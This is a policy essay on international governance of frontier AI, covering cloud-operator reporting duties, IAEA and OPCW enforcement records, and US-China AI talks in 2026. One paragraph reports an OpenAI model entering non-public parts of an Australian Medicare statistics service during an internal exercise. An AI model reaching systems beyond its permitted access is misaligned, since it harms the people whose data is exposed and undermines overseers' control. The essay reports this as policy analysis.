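Governments could also give duties to the company that runs the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and in some cases cut off customers who break the law. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments by checking customers' identities and refusing some transactions or passengers.

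In this case the host state and the neighbour could require the operator to send them both the same report. If the chips ran at 40% of top speed, the job would reach about 10^25 FLOP after 6.9 million chip-hours. The operator would know when this happened and could check that the joint company had notified the Commission. Heim and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the operator would currently need to see the code and data directly to verify what data the company used or whether it ran a particular safety test.

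An operator with the power to cut off customers would also face more pressure from governments. The United States could order it to suspend service to the neighbour's health ministry while the host state ordered it to keep that service running. The partners could reduce this risk by choosing a European operator, but an American supplier could still stop sending chips and spare parts.

Heim and colleagues warn that these duties need to apply in many countries, or developers will move their work to places with weaker oversight. The obvious place for this project to move would be the neighbour's own data centre. The contract should therefore require whoever runs the copy there to keep the same records and report to the same two regulators. The joint company should hand over the weights only after that operator has signed.

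## Would governments accept an international authority and obey it?

A contract can put duties on a cloud company, but an international authority would need governments to accept duties themselves. US consent matters most because the country has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Its current government opposes such an authority on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Five months later the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

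Talks with China have not changed this position. Kratsios supported dialogue in September 2026 but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### The case for national control

Voters can remove a government that bans a useful model or lets a dangerous one through, but they cannot remove the head of an international agency. An authority that could stop a training run would also make decisions about a country's economy and defence, which most people expect their own government to make. This is a strong objection to a body that restricts releases, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, but a weaker one to inspectors who only report their findings to governments that have agreed to admit them.

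Opponents also fear that big companies would write the rules. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed American laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). An international body could be easier to capture than a national one, because the same companies would lobby it further from the courts and newspapers that watch them at home.

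Treaties are also slow to negotiate. Governments spent six years, from 1995 to 2001, negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States then rejected the draft because it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". If the compute used for the largest models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about 4,000-fold over the next six years.

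The same convention provides the best example of a rival cheating. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and went on to build a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. But the convention had no inspectors, so one could equally argue that it needed them. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubts that inspectors would help with AI. He told Lenta.ru (2026), in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible because the most advanced work is secret and the technology spreads quickly into many other systems. His objection is fair for a ban on software that millions of people already have, but too pessimistic for a declared data centre, where inspectors can at least count the chips.

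The American government does not oppose all verification. In the same week as Kratsios's speech in 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system.

National control also gives foreigners no say. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australian voters have no influence over the American officials who supervise OpenAI, so they depend on what the two governments and the company agree among themselves.

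### What inspectors found and could not compel

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It inspects, evaluates the evidence and reports to its members and the UN Security Council, which decide how to respond (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States the next year froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before the test, but the American offer was mainly what delayed the bomb.

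Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, before the IAEA had visited it. Inspectors went once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles, but Syria refused to let them return. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed any action, and the Council took none.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger formal rights. Its "challenge inspections", which Wasil describes, can begin within 12 hours of notice, but no member is known to have requested one since the organisation opened in 1997. Its ordinary work has gone well, and by 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

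Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, and the next year the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia supported Syria in the Security Council and blocked stronger action.

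Russia itself has faced even less. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and imposed sanctions. Wasil points out that the OPCW opened no official investigation. At Ukraine's request, it did confirm that samples from the front contained a riot-control gas that the convention bans in war, but it did not say who had used it. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023, but it remains a member of the organisation.

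Inspectors' main findings held up in these cases, and the outcome depended on whether a permanent member of the Security Council protected the accused. Enforcement is harder for AI because two permanent members, the United States and China, own most of the chips. An AI agency that relied on the Council could not enforce anything against either country.

### Iran, before and after the bombing

Both sides cite Iran. An exile group revealed its secret enrichment plant in 2002, inspectors confirmed the breach, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from those sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States nevertheless withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Supporters of national control take this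 history as evidence that the agreement was bad. It also shows how hard it is to keep a country in an agreement once it stops receiving the benefits it was promised.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day and the United States later joined in. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which in the agency's "significant quantities" is

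440 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6,

or roughly enough for ten bombs after further enrichment.

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). The agency is "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared last year but has never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). It does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). The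 IAEA aims to detect a loss of nuclear material within about a month, but it had been unable to check for 17 months.

Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran replies that its attackers caused the interruption. It has called routine inspections under attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to its state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). The nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA now asks only for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

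Iran has obvious reasons to hide what it has left, but part of its complaint would also apply to data centres. An attacker could use a register of sites to choose targets, and Iran's forces have published the position of the Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi. A host that feared an attack might let inspectors count its chips but not let them take away the floor plans.

### Two readings of the record

Wasil concludes that inspectors provide facts that governments cannot easily get elsewhere, and that enforcement fails when relations between the great powers break down. Compliance is unlikely to stay constant over decades. Wasil argues that an AI agreement can succeed without lasting forever, because its purpose would be to give a joint laboratory time to learn how to build very advanced AI safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years.

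Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote about the same problem during the bombing of Iran. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he writes that an inspectorate needs two things, access and credibility. The IAEA largely had both, and hardly anyone disputed its main conclusions about Iran, but war broke out anyway. Brundage still favours an AI version and thinks chips would be easier to track than nuclear material because their supply chain is narrow.

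Brundage's more original point is that inspections often can't establish the facts that matter most. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. In AI, inspectors might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

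Diplomats might also have less time to respond to a violation of an AI agreement. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb so that they would have time to respond. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI might be months or hours, and that nobody knows yet. Even months would be a problem at the current pace of enforcement. The IAEA's board first found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions 15 months later. In that time, a site with 25,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could complete almost four training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An AI agreement therefore needs some penalties that take effect automatically, before anyone votes.

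### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

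Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes points out that public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly, but officials would first have to decide that the event was worth reporting.

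In a speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release in the November round. China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the result Bessent announced was an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work.

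The fate of the dialogue itself is less clear. On the eve of the summit, neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue, and Bessent did not mention a session in his account of Shenzhen. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day the two leaders met. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Small agreements can lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. That treaty needed no inspectors because each side could detect the other's tests from a distance, but hidden training runs are harder to detect. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong, so the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful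 system. This would be a much bigger step because it would affect companies' products, not only communication between officials.

### The employees' letter

Some of the pressure for such a step comes from AI companies' own employees. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments could pay for these tools without accepting an international authority, and much of the work would overlap with building the sensors and chip registries that a shared data centre needs.

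The letter is good evidence that many people close to the technology want the option of slowing down, but poor evidence of what governments will accept. Two months after it appeared, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The governments most willing to join an international monitoring body, such as those of Finland and Norway, own few AI chips.

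### Reasons to join and stay

A government is likely to keep to an agreement while leaving would cost it more than staying. Computing time gives partners in a shared data centre a cost they can calculate. Suppose a country has a tenth of a site with 10,000 H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, replacing its 1,000 chips would cost

1,000 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours ≈ $22 million a year.

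If the chips have four useful years left, expulsion would cost the country about $88 million at constant prices. With six months left, it would cost $11 million. The threat of expulsion weakens as the hardware ages and strengthens again when the partners buy more. They could keep it fairly steady by replacing a quarter of the chips each year rather than all at once.

Access to new chips is a stronger incentive for most countries, because they have nowhere else to buy them. It has little effect on the United States, and restricting it has pushed China to build up its own suppliers. The incentive also works only if the supplier keeps its promises. Since the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement, a cautious government will worry that it could obey every rule and still lose its licences if Washington changes its mind. Chips already installed at a jointly controlled site are a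 more reliable reward than a promise of future ones.

A government deciding whether to leave a joint project should consider only what it would lose from then on, because staying won't recover the money it has already spent. The treaty that set up ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, addressed this by barring members from withdrawing in the first ten years and requiring any that leave later to still pay their share of the construction costs. China, Russia, the United States and the EU are all still members, despite sanctions and a war in Europe. However, the project is many years late, and fusion power offers nobody a quick military advantage.

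Fear of exclusion has worked well at least once, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty forbids members to trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, and a fund helps poorer members pay for substitutes. Every UN member has joined. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that affordable substitutes soon appeared. AI also has few suppliers, but there is no substitute for a powerful model that a country wants to build.

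Excluded countries can also form their own club. When a reporter asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)). China can already offer the World AI Cooperation Organization to countries that feel left out. The threat of exclusion is therefore most useful against the few countries that both clubs would refuse.

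### Do fewer partners make it easier?

Regional partners have an easier task. They choose one another, and none of them needs to trust a rival superpower. They mostly want computing time, and a violation usually means that one of them has taken too much of it. They can also agree on penalties that do not depend on the offender's cooperation.

In October 2021 the European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an order to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted more than €300 million from the EU funds it owed Poland. The Polish parliament abolished the chamber in 2022, although the wider dispute continued. So even an EU member may defy the court, but it cannot easily stop the Union from withholding money. The operator of a shared data centre could withhold computing time in the same way. The country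 with 1,000 chips would lose computing time worth about $60,000 a day, and the contract could make this penalty automatic once an auditor had confirmed the breach.

Other regions have no such court, but mutual dependence can also help keep governments to their agreements. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and closed their borders to it. Qatar kept sending about 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day through a pipeline to the Emirates throughout the dispute, which ended in 2021. The Emirates needed the gas for electricity, and Qatar wanted to remain known as a supplier that honours its contracts. ASEAN has had less success with exclusion. It has kept Myanmar's generals out of its summits since they ignored a peace plan they had accepted in 2021, but their conduct has not changed. The generals were fighting for survival, however,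 and few governments would consider computing time that important.

A small group also has weaknesses. The host can seize the building, and if one of four partners leaves, the group loses perhaps a quarter of its budget. An outside supplier can override the partners' decisions. Partners can reduce the first two risks with deposits, exit payments and a second site, but they can do little about the third while they depend on American chips.

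Getting governments to obey rules at shared facilities is easier than getting them to accept limits on their own training, but it would also achieve less. Full compliance at all seven EU gigafactories would settle who gets the machines and who may inspect them, without limiting what the United States and China train at home.
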